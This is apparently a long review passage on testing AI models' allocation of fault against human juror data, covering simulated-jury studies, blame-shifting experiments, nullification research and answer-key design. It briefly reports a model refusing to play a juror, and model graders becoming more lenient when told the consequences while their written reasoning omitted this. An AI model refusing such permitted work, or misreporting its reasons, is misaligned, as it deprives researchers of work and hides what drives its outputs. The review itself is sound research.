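Compared with people, the models seemed harsher on the defendant in their ratings but much more lenient in their verdicts.

Both results can be true because a verdict also depends on how sure a juror must be to convict. A juror who thinks guilt is 64 percent likely should acquit if the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models applied this standard more strictly than people did. Some of the models' answers included the explanation that a not-guilty verdict does not mean the defendant is innocent.

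The models' ratings also varied less than people's. Their standard deviation was 2.7 points for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 for people, depending on the version of the case. The next table shows how this affects verdicts, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve around the averages above, with a standard deviation of 27 for people and 9 for the models.

| Rating needed to convict | People who convict | Models that convict |
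|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 percent | 65 percent |
| 71 | 33 percent | 20 percent |

If people and models both convicted at 60, the models would convict more often, because most of their ratings are a little above that. The narrow spread can't explain their low conviction rate by itself. The actual verdicts fit a cutoff of about 60 for people and 71 for the models. These estimates are rough because they assume the ratings follow a bell curve, which real ratings are unlikely to do exactly.

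A test that asks about fault shares can take its cutoff from the law. A model contradicts itself if it gives a victim 45 percent of the fault and then answers that the victim was mostly to blame. A researcher would notice this only by asking for both the share and the verdict.

How the researchers presented the case also affected the answers. The defendant was a dentist in some versions and a landscaper in others. When the models judged one transcript at a time, they rated the dentist slightly more likely to be guilty, but when o1 saw both together, it consistently rated the landscaper more likely to be guilty. A model may answer differently when it can see which fact the researcher changed, so matched versions of an accident should go into separate sessions.

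### Twenty-five questions about reasonableness

Whether a juror assigns someone any share of the fault can depend on how much care the juror considers reasonable. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home and what percentage of its profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features.

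About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the other half gave the ideal amount. The researchers compared the models' answers with the reasonable amounts. The models came from six companies and dated from 2024 and 2025. Each answered every question 20 times, giving only a number and no reasoning.

The researchers ran three statistical tests on each question. In the first, the spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions. In the second, the whole distribution of answers differed on 23. The third estimated the chance that a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. This chance differed significantly from 50 percent on 19 questions, but was at least 80 percent or at most 20 percent on only four.

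Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgments, and that their average or median is not "wildly divergent" from people's on any question. That is fair for most of the questions, but hard to accept for the one about how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal, where the median was 10 days for people and 90 for the models.

The models' answers were usually more alike than people's. At least half of their answers about the length of a police traffic stop were identical, while a typical person was 3 minutes from the human median. At least half of their prices for a permit to demonstrate in a public park were $50, while a typical person was $75 from the median. The paper lists this typical distance from the median for 22 questions, and the models varied less than people on 13, equally on 4 and more on 5.

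Nearly all the models answered 24 hours to the question about landlords' notice. Patel and colleagues interpret this as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule. They doubt that models could have learned the answers to such questions directly from their training data, but the models may have learned this one, since California law, for example, presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable.

A narrow spread is fine when a model gives only its own judgment, since we would want a judge to give the same answer to the same case every time, but it is a problem when researchers or lawyers use many model answers to represent a population. Suppose juries would put a victim's share of the fault at 45 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If their figures followed a bell curve, about 23 percent of juries would reach 51 percent, and the victim would receive nothing under a rule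 that bars recovery at that level. Simulated juries with the same average but a standard deviation of 2 points would almost never reach it, so a lawyer who relied on them would wrongly tell the victim that the claim was nearly safe.

The same mistake could affect an answer key. If a researcher had twenty models judge an accident and they all gave the pedestrian between 18 and 22 percent of the blame, the case would look much clearer than it does to people.

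### Leaning towards companies and the government

On several questions, the models' median answers were more favourable than people's to a company or the government.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on additional safety features | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| Time an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
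| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

This suggests a bias, but some answers went the other way. Compared with people, the models tended to set a lower price for the permit to demonstrate, tolerate fewer data breaches at a technology company and allow a builder less for unexpected costs. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the questions to detect such a bias.

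The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated. For example, the similarity score was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women, and the two groups gave significantly different answers on only two of the 25 questions.

A bias towards companies could matter a great deal when a person and a company share the fault. Suppose a carmaker spends 8 percent of its profits on additional safety features, and a distracted driver crashes one of its cars. That is about half of what the median person considered reasonable, but more than the median model answer. A model that applied the lower standard might decide that the carmaker was not negligent. Since the shares have to add up to 100 percent, the driver would then receive all the fault.

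In the Tesla case, moving even 10 points of fault from the company to the driver would have reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by $12.9 million. A test that allows errors of 15 points either way would accept that shift in any single case. To detect a bias toward companies, a researcher would have to check whether a model's errors favour them across many cases.

Another approach is to write each case twice, changing only who the party is. Driver B's double-parked van could belong to a neighbour in one version and a delivery company in the other. People might also blame the two differently, since a company can train its drivers and plan their routes. The researcher would therefore need human answers to both versions before calling a difference in the model's answers a bias.

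### The right factors in the wrong amounts

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, takes a more favourable view of models as stand-ins for people. Arbel repeats published experiments with models, giving each version of a case to a fresh session with no record of the others, then checks whether changing a fact moves the models' judgments in the same direction as people's. This avoids assuming that a model's rating of 6 means the same as a person's.

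One of these experiments concerned negligence. In Christopher Jaeger's original study, people judged someone who had not taken a precaution before an accident. Either 90 percent of people took the precaution or only 10 percent did, and it was either cheap enough to be worth taking or too expensive. Participants said whether the person was negligent and how confident they were, and Jaeger combined the two answers into a score on a 21-point scale.

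| Change to the case | Increase in people's scores | Increase in models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| The precaution is common instead of rare | 4.98 points | 9.71 points |
| The precaution is cheap instead of expensive | 1.11 points | 4.41 points |

Legal textbooks generally treat common practice only as evidence of what is reasonable, and economic accounts of negligence emphasise the cost of the precaution. The judgments of Jaeger's participants depended much more on what other people did, and so did those of six of the seven models Arbel tested, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply repeating the textbooks.

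However, the models greatly exaggerated both effects. Jaeger's study was small, so the true effects for people may be larger than the table shows, but the models' averages are outside the 95 percent confidence intervals for both. For people, commonness also mattered about 4.5 times as much as cost, but for the models it mattered only 2.2 times as much. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal sources that cost should matter.

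The exaggeration is harder to interpret because the score combines a verdict with confidence in that verdict. A model might weigh the facts as people do but express more certainty, which would also widen the gap between the two versions. Fault shares would avoid this ambiguity. If a model gave 90 percent of the fault to a driver who skipped a common precaution, and people gave that driver 65 percent, confidence could not explain the difference unless the model had misunderstood the question.

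Arbel also reproduced two findings about consent and contracts. Models, like people, rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. They also rated a lie about the essential nature of a transaction as undermining consent more than a lie about another important fact.

### Simulating particular people

Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, gave models the harder task of reproducing the ratings of particular people. In early attempts, Claude usually refused to play a juror. When the researchers asked for a realistic jury, the models invented characters such as a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ, or included Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*.

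The researchers then recruited about 1,200 people who were eligible for jury service. Each read about a robbery case in which another defendant had confessed. The confession had four versions, one that named the accused and three that referred to him less directly, and each participant saw one of them. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find the accused guilty. For each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the same case and that person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked for a rating.

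| | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | -0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | -2.34 |

Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the signed error, so it shows whether a model tends to rate too high or too low. GPT-4.1 was almost exactly right on average, but its ratings were typically 2.5 points away from those of the people it was imitating. Claude consistently underrated the confession, while Gemini tended to overrate it. Some models also made larger errors when imitating people who had low incomes, had less education, or belonged to ethnic minorities.

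Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with 2.03, the average distance between a person's rating and the group's mean, and conclude that all three models did worse than the human baseline. But a program that gave the group's mean every time would also have an error of 2.03, and it would be useless for simulating a jury because its ratings would have no spread.

A model that drew its ratings at random from the same distribution as people's would be a more realistic simulation, matching both their average and their spread, but it would do worse by this measure. If the ratings followed a bell curve, it would typically be about 2.9 points away from any one person, because two random people typically differ more from each other than one person does from the average. GPT-4.1's 2.52 is lower than that, and Gemini's 2.93 is about the same. Claude's tendency to rate the confession more than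 two points too low is therefore much stronger evidence of failure than the comparison with 2.03.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. If people rated one confession 8 and another 6, a model that rated them 5.7 and 3.7 would match people perfectly by Arbel's standard, since the difference in wording changes its rating by the same amount as theirs. By Harrington and Stillwell's standard, it would be 2.3 points too low both times. For fault shares, meeting Arbel's standard could show that a model gives a driver more blame for speeding, but not that the 70 percent it assigned the driver was right.

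Harrington and Stillwell also trained an open-source model on their participants' answers. They report significant gains in accuracy but describe the results as preliminary. Their data cover only four wordings of one confession, so a model could improve a great deal by learning the usual ratings for those four, without getting any better at judging other evidence.

### Giving jurors a background

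Researchers who want more varied answers can give each simulated juror a different background. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) did this with 20 models and 500 invented criminal cases, collecting about 432,000 decisions. Each case had twelve jurors, ranging from very conservative to very liberal, and two alternative defendants, one who fitted common stereotypes and one who did not. The models judged each defendant with and without the defendant's statement to the court.

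The models usually kept the same verdict after reading the statement. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made the verdicts slightly harsher on average, sometimes because the simulated juror treated an expression of remorse as an admission of guilt. How well the statement worked depended more on whether the defendant's background suited the juror's politics than on how emotional or remorseful the statement was. Conservative jurors were generally harsher than liberal ones.

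Wu points out that research on human jurors has found similar patterns. But the variation in this experiment came largely from the juror profiles, which GPT-5.4 wrote and which each included a political position. A model told to play a strong conservative may give harsh answers because it associates conservatives with harshness. Harrington and Stillwell noticed something similar in informal trials, where a simulated white veteran often emphasised law and order. Profiles can therefore widen the spread of answers without making the simulated jurors disagree for the reasons people do.

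In a test of shared fault, the profile given to a simulated juror could change how it divides the blame, even if everyone's conduct stayed the same. A juror described as a keen cyclist might put less of the blame on a cyclist who was hit by a car. Real cyclists might do so too, but researchers would have to ask them to find out by how much.

Wu's set of cases, *JuryBench*, covers only criminal charges, so the simulated jurors never had to divide fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) concerns civil fault shared among a victim, a company that deploys an AI system and the person using it, but the jurors in that experiment are people.

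## What human jurors do when a party is removed or the consequences are shown

The people in that experiment divided the fault for each harm three times. The story stayed the same, but after the first round they learned that one party could not bear fault, and after the second they learned the consequences of their percentages. Their answers give some idea of how much fault shares depend on things other than what each party did.

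In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They registered their predictions and main analyses in advance. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 records, each containing one person's answers to one case.

Participants first had to learn that an act counts as a fault if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They practised on a pensioner who loses his Social Security benefits to an identity thief. Posting his Social Security number online counts as a fault, but living to retirement does not, even though the theft would not have happened if he had died earlier.

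### The leaked novel

In one of the cases, an author emails his unpublished novel to a few friends as an ordinary PDF, having forgotten his publisher's advice to consider view-only links. Instead of reading it, one friend, an editor, uploads it to an AI system called GenAIZ and asks for feedback he can use. The company behind GenAIZ trains it on uploads unless users opt out. Strangers later get GenAIZ to reproduce long passages, which they post online, and the publisher cancels a $100,000 book deal. The author sues the editor and the company.

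In the first round, participants answered yes-or-no questions about the author, the editor and the company, such as whether each could have prevented the leak. They then divided 100 percent of the fault among those three and the AI system. Before the second round, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so they had to divide the fault among the other three.

Before the third round, the participants studied two legal rules and passed a short quiz on them. A randomly chosen third learned two rules without a threshold, comparative negligence and several liability. The others learned a threshold rule in place of one of these. Everyone then divided the fault again while a calculator on the page showed the most that each defendant could owe and the most that the author could collect. Nguyen and colleagues reminded participants of their previous answers each time,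 so that nobody would change a number because they had forgotten it.

### Where the AI system's share went

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) put some fault on the AI system at least once. Counted by single record, participants blamed the AI in 97 of 389. They did so in about 40 percent of records for the leaked novel, but in 10 percent for the case of a man who harmed his kidneys by fasting, which a friend had suggested adding to an AI's safe diet plan.

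Some participants treated the AI as an independent wrongdoer. In a case where GenAIZ deleted a shop's files while fixing another business's website, one person assigned 65 percent of the fault to the AI and no separate blame to its maker, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another assigned the AI 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Participants who thought everyday AI systems can plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to assign fault to the AI in the stories.

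Nguyen and colleagues use two standards for what should happen to the AI's share of the blame when the AI can no longer have one. They illustrate these with three participants who all began by giving the author 10 percent of the blame, the company 40, the editor 35 and the AI system 15.

Under the first yardstick, the company takes on its product's entire share, so the author gets 10 percent of the blame, the company 55 and the editor 35. The law treats employers similarly. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64 percent, above the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability.

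By the second yardstick, the other three parties' shares stay in the same proportion to one another. Dividing each original share by 85 percent, the total without the AI, gives about 12, 47 and 41 percent. Rules for reallocating the share of a defendant who cannot pay usually work the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the victim's or user's share of the blame exceeds the yardstick's limit by more than a small tolerance. The three participants' second answers differed a good deal. The last two columns of the table apply legal rules to the author's $100,000 loss.

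| Author / company / editor | Leakage, first yardstick | Leakage, second yardstick | Company owes under several liability | Company owes if joint and several liability starts at 51 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | No | No | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | Yes | No | $47,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | Yes | Yes | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The third participant cut the company's share from 40 to 30 percent after learning that the company's own product could not be at fault. The author's share rose from 10 to 25 percent, which would cost him $15,000 even if both defendants could pay.

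By the first yardstick, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. It went to the victim alone in 23 of them, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. By the second yardstick, it leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27 percent. (In the other two, the AI had received all the fault, which left no proportions to keep.)

The 73 percent figure depends on the view that the company should inherit the AI's whole share of the blame. It counts jurors as leaking blame even if they only dropped the AI and rescaled the other shares, which is not an odd thing to do. The 27 percent figure is better evidence of a real distortion, because these jurors moved more fault to the victim or the user than rescaling required, although they had learned nothing new about either. But the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault among all four parties a second time, so we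 can't tell how many of the 26 records come from jurors who just changed their minds.

### Right about the order, wrong about the amounts

Nguyen and colleagues also used the yes-or-no answers to test the Path Model of Blame, which they turned into a ranking of parties by blame. A party who caused the harm on purpose comes first. Parties who caused it unintentionally come next, starting with those who had both a duty to prevent it and the ability to, then those who had only one of these, then those who had neither. A party who did not help cause the harm comes last.

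The researchers predicted that a higher-ranked party would get at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one and that parties of equal rank would get shares within 10 points of each other. The full set of predictions held in about 45 percent of records. Without the equal-rank prediction, the figure rose to 79 percent in the first round and 78 percent in the second.

Dropping a requirement can only raise agreement, so they also compared each prediction with the result of randomly shuffling a juror's three shares among the parties.

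| Prediction, second round | Pairs of parties that fit | Fit after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rank gets at least as much fault | 84 percent | 58 percent |
| Equal rank gets shares within 10 points | 37 percent | 27 percent |

On the facts participants received, the author could have prevented the leak but had no duty to, while the editor and the company had both the duty and the ability. The ranking correctly implies that most people will blame the author least. It also implies that the editor and the company should receive about equal blame, but people often blame them unequally. Yes-or-no answers can't show how badly someone neglected a duty. They also don't account for a juror who assigns the AI's share to the company, as in the 10/55/35 answer, which puts the company 20 points above the editor.

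Someone writing an answer key for an AI model could therefore use a list of such facts to decide which party should get more of the fault, but would still need people's own percentages to decide how much more. People may also agree less about the order in real disputes, because the parties to a lawsuit argue about whether anyone had a duty or could have prevented the harm. Participants here had a one-line description that more or less settled each fact.

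### What happened when the calculator appeared

The threshold rules in the third round were contributory negligence, a 50 percent bar on the victim's claim, joint and several liability for any defendant at fault, and joint and several liability for a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the cases so that many jurors' divisions of blame would fall just on the side of a threshold that hurt the victim. A juror who pitied the victim could then help by shifting only a little of the blame.

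Under ordinary joint and several liability, 88 percent of the relevant second-round answers fell in the intended range, but only 40 percent did under the 50 percent bar and 23 percent under contributory negligence. Many jurors therefore had little reason to change anything.

Very few records crossed a threshold. Of the 258 from people who had learned a threshold rule, 10 (3.9 percent) crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. Of the 131 from people who had not, 3 (2.3 percent) crossed the same threshold. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Combining all four, the researchers estimate that learning about a threshold made a finding on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The effect is probably real but small, and it could be close to zero.

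Some of the crossings look deliberate. One juror, under contributory negligence, cut the author's share from 20 percent to 0 after deciding that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Another raised the company's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, assuming that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe. Nothing in the story suggested this. A third lowered the share of the shop owner who lost his files from 50 percent to 49, called it "a small adjustment" and gave the same reasons as before.

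Five of the ten crossings came with an explanation, and none of the five mentioned the legal rule or what the victim would gain. The closest came from a juror who thought the company should be "fined at a higher rate". Nguyen and colleagues call this explaining away. That fairly describes the move to exactly 51 percent, but people who reread a case can also notice something new in good faith. Comparing these explanations with those of people who crossed a line they knew nothing about would help distinguish the two, but there were only three such records.

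The design may also have made jurors reluctant to change their figures when money became involved, because they could see their earlier figures and had defended them in writing only minutes before. In a courtroom, jurors usually hear the rule before they settle on any number.

### Juries that knew the rule from the start

The gap is much larger in real verdicts. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compared 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005, 388 from states that then used pure comparative negligence and 435 from states with a 51 percent bar.

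| Victim's fault share | Findings in pure states | Findings in states with a 51 percent bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 percent | 50.0 percent | 52.0 percent |
| 40 to 49 percent | 12.1 percent | 19.5 percent |
| Exactly 50 percent | 16.0 percent | 20.9 percent |
| 51 to 100 percent | 21.9 percent | 7.6 percent |

Juries in states with a bar put most of the fault on the victim about a third as often as juries in states without one, and they more often set the victim's share just below the bar. After controlling for the type of case, the parties and the state's population, Best and Donohue estimate that a bar makes juries 21.5 percentage points less likely to put more than 50 percent of the fault on the victim.

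Victims who expect a jury to find them mostly at fault have little reason to sue in a state that would then bar them from recovering damages, so some of the missing cases probably never reached a jury. Best and Donohue accept this but argue that it can't explain the extra findings of 40 to 50 percent fault, since victims near the cutoff would also be wary of suing.

That argument needs care because if the cases above 50 percent disappear, every other category becomes a larger share of the remainder. A rough check is to remove those cases from both groups. Juries then assign the victim 40 to 49 percent of the blame in 15 percent of the remaining cases in pure states and 21 percent in states with a bar. For exactly 50 percent of the blame, the figures are 20 percent and 23 percent. The excess just below 50 percent remains, but most of the excess at exactly 50 percent could be a side effect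 of the missing cases.

Wisconsin judges are not allowed to tell jurors about the bar, yet only one of the 28 Wisconsin juries assigned the victim more than 50 percent of the blame. Best and Donohue suggest that jurors there may have known the rule anyway. It is also possible that most victims with that much blame never went to trial.

An experiment avoids this problem by giving every jury the same case. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998), in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, showed 489 students a four-hour video of a trial, then had them deliberate in 84 juries. The case came from a real accident in Indiana, in which a 16-year-old girl pulled out from a side road in front of a pizza company's truck and suffered severe brain damage. Jurors could blame her, the company or the state, which had built the dangerous junction. The researchers told only some of the juries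 about Indiana's 51 percent bar.

| | Juries not told of the bar | Juries told of the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Average share for the company | 16.3 percent | 29.3 percent |
| Average share for the state | 18.1 percent | 14.7 percent |
| Average share for both defendants | 34.4 percent | 44.0 percent |
| Juries that put the victim at 50 percent or less | 30 percent | 40 percent |

The increase of almost 10 points in the defendants' combined share is well beyond what chance would usually produce. It fell entirely on the company, whose driver the victim's lawyer had spent most of the trial attacking. The last difference in the table is only weak evidence, because most of the juries started far from the bar. (The lawyer also mentioned the bar in his closing speech to the juries that learned of it, so the effect isn't due to the judge's instructions alone.)

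When these jurors were asked directly in a later survey, 38 percent agreed that the bar had led them to assign more fault to the defendants. Nobody in the newer experiment volunteered anything similar. The difference in effect size also makes sense, since the students who learned of the bar had no earlier figure to stick to.

When the victim won, juries that knew about the bar awarded about $2.6 million on average, compared with $3.2 million from juries that didn't. Across all juries, including those that awarded nothing, the average was roughly $1 million in both groups. Comparing only these overall averages would hide the bar's effect on the jurors.

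Hiding the rule from jurors also causes problems. Leibman and colleagues recount that in states with a 50 percent bar, juries that didn't know the rule often split the fault evenly, which seemed a safe choice but left the victim with nothing. Wisconsin responded by raising its bar to 51 percent.

Jurors also seem to have applied contributory negligence less strictly than the law required. Shanley's *Comparative Negligence and Jury Behavior* (1985) analysed 675 car accident trials in San Francisco in the 1970s, about half under contributory negligence, the old all-or-nothing rule, and half under comparative negligence. The new rule raised awards less than it could have, because juries "do not strictly follow either law". This fits the California Supreme Court's complaint that jurors were already departing from the old rule, though we can't tell from the awards what shares of fault the jurors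 had in mind.

### A proposal to make the company pay

Nguyen and colleagues think their results support a narrow change in the law. Two or more parties who carelessly deploy or use a generative AI system and together cause an unintended, indivisible harm would be jointly and severally liable. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution, and the European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software, let a victim claim the full sum from any liable business.

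The third participant put 25 percent of the fault on the author, 30 percent on the company and 45 percent on an editor who cannot pay. Under the proposal, the author would collect $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000, but he would still lose the $15,000 that came from his own share rising from 10 to 25 percent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal would restore none of the lost compensation in the 23 records where blame shifted only to the victim.

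They also argue that jurors would not invent fault by an innocent company to get the victim paid. Their estimate for ordinary joint and several liability was only 0.6 points, but the confidence interval runs from -6.4 to 7.5. In the two cases that tested this, participants also read that the company had not been shown to have caused anything. Jurors who had heard experts disagree about whether the company caused the harm would find it easier to give it 1 percent of the fault, which is all the rule requires. The experiment did not address whether the change would make companies more careful, as the researchers hope, or mainly burden small ones.

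### Two checks for an AI model

The experiment tested only people, so it doesn't show how an AI model would divide the fault in these cases. But its two changes would be good checks on a model, because they leave everyone's conduct the same.

In the first check, the removal check, a researcher asks a model to divide the fault among all the parties, then gives it the same case with one party excluded. Suppose a model agrees with the jury about the accident with the double-parked van, giving driver A 70 percent of the fault, the woman 20 and driver B 10. If the researcher excludes driver B and the model keeps the other shares in proportion, the woman gets 22 percent and driver A 78. If the model gives her 35, her share has risen by 15 points although B had only 10, so some of A's fault has moved to her too. The researcher should also repeat the original question without removing anyone, to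 see how much the model's answers vary anyway.

When the missing party is an AI system or an employee, the company behind it should arguably take on its share of the blame, and either standard is defensible. For the leaked novel, a fair test would accept 47 to 55 percent for the company and 10 to 12 percent for the author, allowing for rounding. It would reject the answer that gives the company 30 percent and the author 25.

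The second is a consequence check, in which the researcher gives the model the same case twice, once with no mention of money and once with the legal rule and the resulting payments. If the question is how much each party was at fault, the shares of blame should stay the same. The two versions should go into separate sessions, as with other matched cases.

The limited evidence on how consequences affect models is mixed. In *Context Over Content* (2026), models graded 1,520 responses written by other models. They became more lenient when the instructions included a sentence about what would follow from their grades, but their written reasoning did not mention it. They resembled the jurors who crossed a threshold and wrote about something else. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) took experiments originally run on human judges and repeated them with eight models. Sympathy for a party did not sway any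 of the models, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every decision. Neither paper asked a model to divide fault, and a model that ignores sympathy when applying a rule might still respond to it when choosing a percentage.

The ordinary scoring of fault shares would miss this problem. A change in the victim's share from 51 percent to 49 is well within a tolerance of 15 points, but under a 51 percent bar it decides whether the victim recovers anything. The researcher should therefore choose cases close to a threshold, run each version many times, and count how often the answers land on either side. The researcher should also compare the model's explanations across versions. If they mention a new fact about the company's conduct only when the payments are shown, the payments may have influenced the answer, even if the fact is true.

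Real juries would probably fail this check, judging by the Indiana experiment. The people who supply the answer key for a test of moral reasoning should therefore divide the fault without seeing what anyone would pay. Otherwise, a model could lose marks for ignoring a threshold that has nothing to do with what the parties did.

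## How to build and score a graded test

Several design choices determine what a test can reveal, including who supplies the answer key and under what conditions. The table lists the main choices in seven studies of AI models.

| Study | What the model answers | Who supplied the key | Scoring | What the format can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | One of five verdicts on a Reddit dispute | Nobody; the model's verdict on the original post stands in | How often a rewrite changes the verdict | How far the judgment moved |
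| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | The same verdicts, open to revision in a debate | Nobody | How often models revise and agree | Whether models that agree would divide the blame alike |
| Zhang and colleagues | The one agent and one step behind a failure | Three experts, who settled on one answer | Exact match | How several agents share the fault |
| In and colleagues | The steps that contributed to a failure | Three experts, with their differences kept | Match with the steps the experts marked | How serious each mistake was |
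| Yu and colleagues | A level from "no" to "high" for each person | Two psychologists, where they agreed | Exact match and rank correlation | Shares of fault, and any contested case |
| Xiang and colleagues | A rating from 0 to 10 for each contestant | Participants in an earlier experiment | Correlation | Whether the implied split is right |
| Tamura and Shin | Shares of 100 for two parties | A language model | Exact match, distance from the key, main party | How close the model is to people |

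The design proposed below combines fault shares with an answer key of human judgments that preserves their disagreements, something none of the seven does. Most of its parts come from published work, but the whole design does not appear in any single study.

### Three questions about each case

In the first question about the accident with the double-parked van, the model would rate how much blame each person deserves, from 0 to 20. In the second, it would divide 100 percent of the fault among the three people. In the third, it would be given a legal rule and work out what each driver has to pay.

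The model gives its ratings before it divides the 100 points, because otherwise it might just convert the points into ratings, which would then add no information.

The scale stops at 20 because models use longer scales badly. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer factual and mathematical questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78 and 92 percent of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 68 percent of its answers, but only 79 percent of those answers were correct. With a scale from 0 to 20, every model's confidence predicted better whether its answer was correct, but a scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse.

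Confidence and blame are different, so a researcher should try both scales on a few pilot cases. Fault shares have to stay in percentages because the legal thresholds are percentages. Using an unusual range such as 0 to 73 doesn't solve the problem, since the models still preferred round numbers. If a model answers 50–50, the researcher can make one driver steadily more careless over several versions of the case. A model that stays at 50–50 throughout is probably giving a default answer.

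A model's answer can also shift towards numbers in the prompt, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the passing mark of 4. With these prompts, seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.7 points, and the share of its grades that reached the passing mark fell by 22 percentage points.

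In a smaller follow-up, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect. The exact score mattered less than whether the prompt included any score, so part of the effect may come from telling a model that someone has already rejected the text.

Plainly irrelevant numbers seem to have weaker effects. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. They gave it a shoplifting case and the total of two dice. Its average sentence was 0.3 months longer when the dice showed 9 than when they showed 3. The difference was 2.5 months in the human experiment they adapted.

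The wider evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in price negotiations, and another in which stronger GPT models remained prone to it even when told to ignore the number. Its own experiment attributes the same number to a random generator in one version and to a reliable source in the other. A test of fault could also vary the source of a number. A police officer's estimate that a driver was 80 percent at fault is evidence, so a model may reasonably move towards it, but the number 80 on a bus should not affect the model's answer.

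The instructions should therefore not illustrate the answer format with a sample split such as 60–40. In some sessions, the researcher should ask only for the shares, to see whether giving ratings first changes them. The payment question should always have its own session, in which the researcher gives the model the rule and its own shares from the second question.

Keeping the legal question separate also helps with the objection that a model may recite doctrine without judging anything. A model trained on thousands of judgments can produce the phrase "failed to keep a proper lookout" and a plausible percentage. The problem is worse with familiar cases. Imperatrice and colleagues found that Jev solved a famous probability problem in all 500 attempts but failed all 500 attempts at an edited version that tested the same rule. A test should therefore use newly written accidents rather than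 known cases such as Nga Li's collision with the taxi.

Asking a model for its reasons is useful, but matched cases, like those with the two late-braking drivers, are better evidence that it is weighing a fact. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) compared models with human annotators on 500 moral questions and collected a rationale for each answer. The models often matched the majority's verdict while emphasising different grounds, such as harm, promise-keeping or what someone deserved.

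### An answer key that keeps disagreement

Each case should go to many people, who answer the first two questions without seeing any payments. The answer key is then the full set of their answers, not just the average. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of competitions built on this idea, in which systems try to predict how annotators will divide over questions such as whether a remark is sarcastic. It reports that many researchers now prefer to preserve disagreement about subjective judgments instead of reconciling it.

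Some disagreement comes from mistakes. In one of the competition's datasets, four annotators labelled each item and explained their labels, then went back and assessed whether each label and explanation made sense. The same procedure would suit fault shares. If someone gives driver B no share of the fault because they thought the van was legally parked, they have misread the case, and the researcher can drop that answer. But the answer should stay if their reason is that everybody double-parks on that street, because that reflects a different view of blame.

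The number of people needed depends on how precise the average has to be. If individual answers vary as much as they did in Votruba's experiment, the average of 28 people's answers will usually be within 10 points of the true mean, and getting within 5 points takes about 110 people. If the researcher uses some people's answers to choose the wording or train a model, the answer key should come from other people. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), for example, trains models on the answers of 80 annotators and tests them against the answers of another 20.

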